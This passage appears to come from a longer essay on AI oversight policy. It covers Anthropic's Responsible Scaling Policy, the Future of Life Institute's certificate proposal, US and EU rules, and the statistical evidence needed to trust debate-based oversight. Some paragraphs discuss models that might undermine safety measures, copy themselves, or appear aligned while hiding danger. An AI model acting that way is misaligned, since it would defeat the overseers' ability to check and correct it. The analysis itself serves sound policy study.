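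### Making oversight a condition

A company can release a model it can't supervise even when oversight research is well funded. Anthropic tried to connect research to release decisions in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sorted models into AI safety levels loosely based on the levels laboratories use for dangerous microbes. Anthropic's own models were then at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without help. Anthropic promised not to train a model at any level until it had the precautions for that level, and to stop training if a model reached a level before those precautions were ready.

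For the lower levels, Anthropic could measure whether the condition was met. It planned to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better training methods. It designed the tests to raise an alarm at about one-sixth of the level of effective compute it was worried about. A model that narrowly avoided the alarm could have at most four times as much effective compute by the next test, which would still leave some margin. This works only if the tests detect the abilities they are meant to, and Anthropic accepted that nobody can establish the full extent of a model's abilities.

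Anthropic's early sketch of Level 4 required enough scientific progress to make an "affirmative case" that a model would not try to undermine safety measures or cause a catastrophe by itself. Failing to find danger would no longer be enough. Anthropic wrote that affirmative evidence of a model's safety was generally not possible at the time and might need research breakthroughs. It mentioned progress in interpretability (the study of models' internal workings), alignment training and evaluation as ways to get such evidence. Debate could count as alignment training, but the policy did not depend on it.

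The Future of Life Institute wanted governments to set legal conditions. A developer would get a certificate only after showing that it had taken suitable measures against the risks and disclosing the risks that remained. Access to large amounts of computing power would depend on a risk assessment. The institute had asked laboratories to pause until they could show that their systems were safe "beyond a reasonable doubt".

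One objection is that a rule can't sensibly require a method that nobody has shown to work. Suppose a law in 2023 had required developers to train their most capable models by debate. By then, the researchers who discovered obfuscated arguments no longer believed their debate rules could prevent them. The protocols that do best in theory date from 2025 and 2026, so the law would have either required an older version or left "debate" so vague that almost any exchange between two models would qualify.

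The experiments of 2026 show that such a law would guarantee little. Kenton et al. and Wells et al. both trained models by debate, so both would have complied, but only the judge in Kenton et al. remained fairly reliable.

A rule can avoid this by requiring a result and leaving the method to the company. Anthropic's affirmative case works this way, as does the Future of Life Institute's proposed certificate. A company could use debate, something better, or a combination, as long as it could show that the model was safe enough. But if no method can yet provide that evidence, the rule becomes a ban on building the model. People who expect a catastrophe will want the company to wait, while those who think the danger is remote will object that the company can't meet the requirement however safe its model is.

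Anthropic accepted that it might have to wait, and said it would manage its finances so it could afford a pause. When the British government promoted "responsible capability scaling" around the Bletchley summit, Anthropic welcomed the idea in its response, *Responsible Capability Scaling*, and said all leading developers should adopt such policies. But the company wrote its own conditions and decided whether it had met them. Its board could change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which was set up to look after the company's public mission. Anthropic also reserved the right to loosen the policy in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards catastrophe.

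Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) kept the central promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risks acceptable. Anthropic said it had revised the policy in response to a year's experience. Revision is sensible when the science is changing, but it also lets a company weaken a voluntary condition just when that condition becomes a burden.

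The US government has moved back and forth between requiring reports from AI developers and placing conditions on release. Biden's order required reports but did not make release depend on their contents. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. In June 2026, another executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release, and stated that it created no licensing requirement. Yet that same month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

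A licence of this kind could give oversight research a lot of influence, because companies would have a strong reason to produce whatever evidence the officials found convincing. But in November 2026, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Without that information, outside researchers can't tell whether officials ask how a company checks answers that its own staff can't judge.

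### Showing the evidence to somebody else

A regulator can ask how well an oversight method works without choosing the method. OpenAI set itself a similar test in 2023, when it wrote in a footnote to its Superalignment plan that solving the problem included producing evidence and arguments that convinced the machine learning and safety community. If it couldn't reach a very high level of confidence, it hoped its findings would at least help others plan. In a later safety case sketch, Buhl and colleagues tried to describe what such evidence would look like for debate.

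Officials could compare this evidence with results from other methods without deciding in advance that debate was good enough. They could also allow for debate working in some settings and failing in others. If a company had good evidence that debate catches errors in programs but none that it catches errors in safety research, a regulator could accept it only for checking programs.

Successful oversight may make a model harder to assess. Anthropic expected that if its work on oversight and related training went well, its models would appear aligned even on very hard tests. That could mean the models were safe, or that they were dangerous and very good at hiding it. Anthropic hoped interpretability could distinguish the two cases, though with great difficulty, and thought this would be almost impossible with other approaches. On this view, a regulator worried about deception could not rely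 on good debate results alone.

Statistical evidence has limits too. A company would need about 300 verdicts in a row without a mistake to be 95% confident that a judge is wrong less than 1% of the time. It would need about 300,000 to show an error rate below 1 in 100,000, roughly what a system making 1,000 irreversible decisions would require. Somebody would have to know the right answer in every case, and the cases would have to resemble those the model will face in use. Nobody has such a set of cases for work beyond human ability, so the company would have to rely on the untested assumption in Bowman's agenda that skill at judging carries over from easier subjects.

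The newer laws tend to favour this role. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model used inside the company gets around its oversight mechanisms, but lets them choose the mechanisms. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers of the most capable models who sign it agree to report their models' risks to the EU's AI Office and explain why they consider those risks acceptable.

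No part of the AI Act, including Article 14, mentions debate, and neither do the other binding rules, SB 53 and the US order that Trump revoked. A company could use debate to help meet some of these duties, but it doesn't have to.

Casper and Mindermann write that better methods are not enough without stronger incentives and accountability, and that companies could have prevented many recent AI incidents with existing methods. A rule about evidence could supply some of those incentives without endorsing debate. If a company said it relied on debate, a regulator could ask for the judge's error rate before and after training, measured on test questions that the debaters couldn't tell apart from other questions. It could also ask what limits the company had placed on the critic, and have outsiders train a new opponent to look for lies that the original missed. A company that relied on another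 method would face different questions, but it would still have to explain how it knew that its supervisors could tell a right answer from a wrong one.
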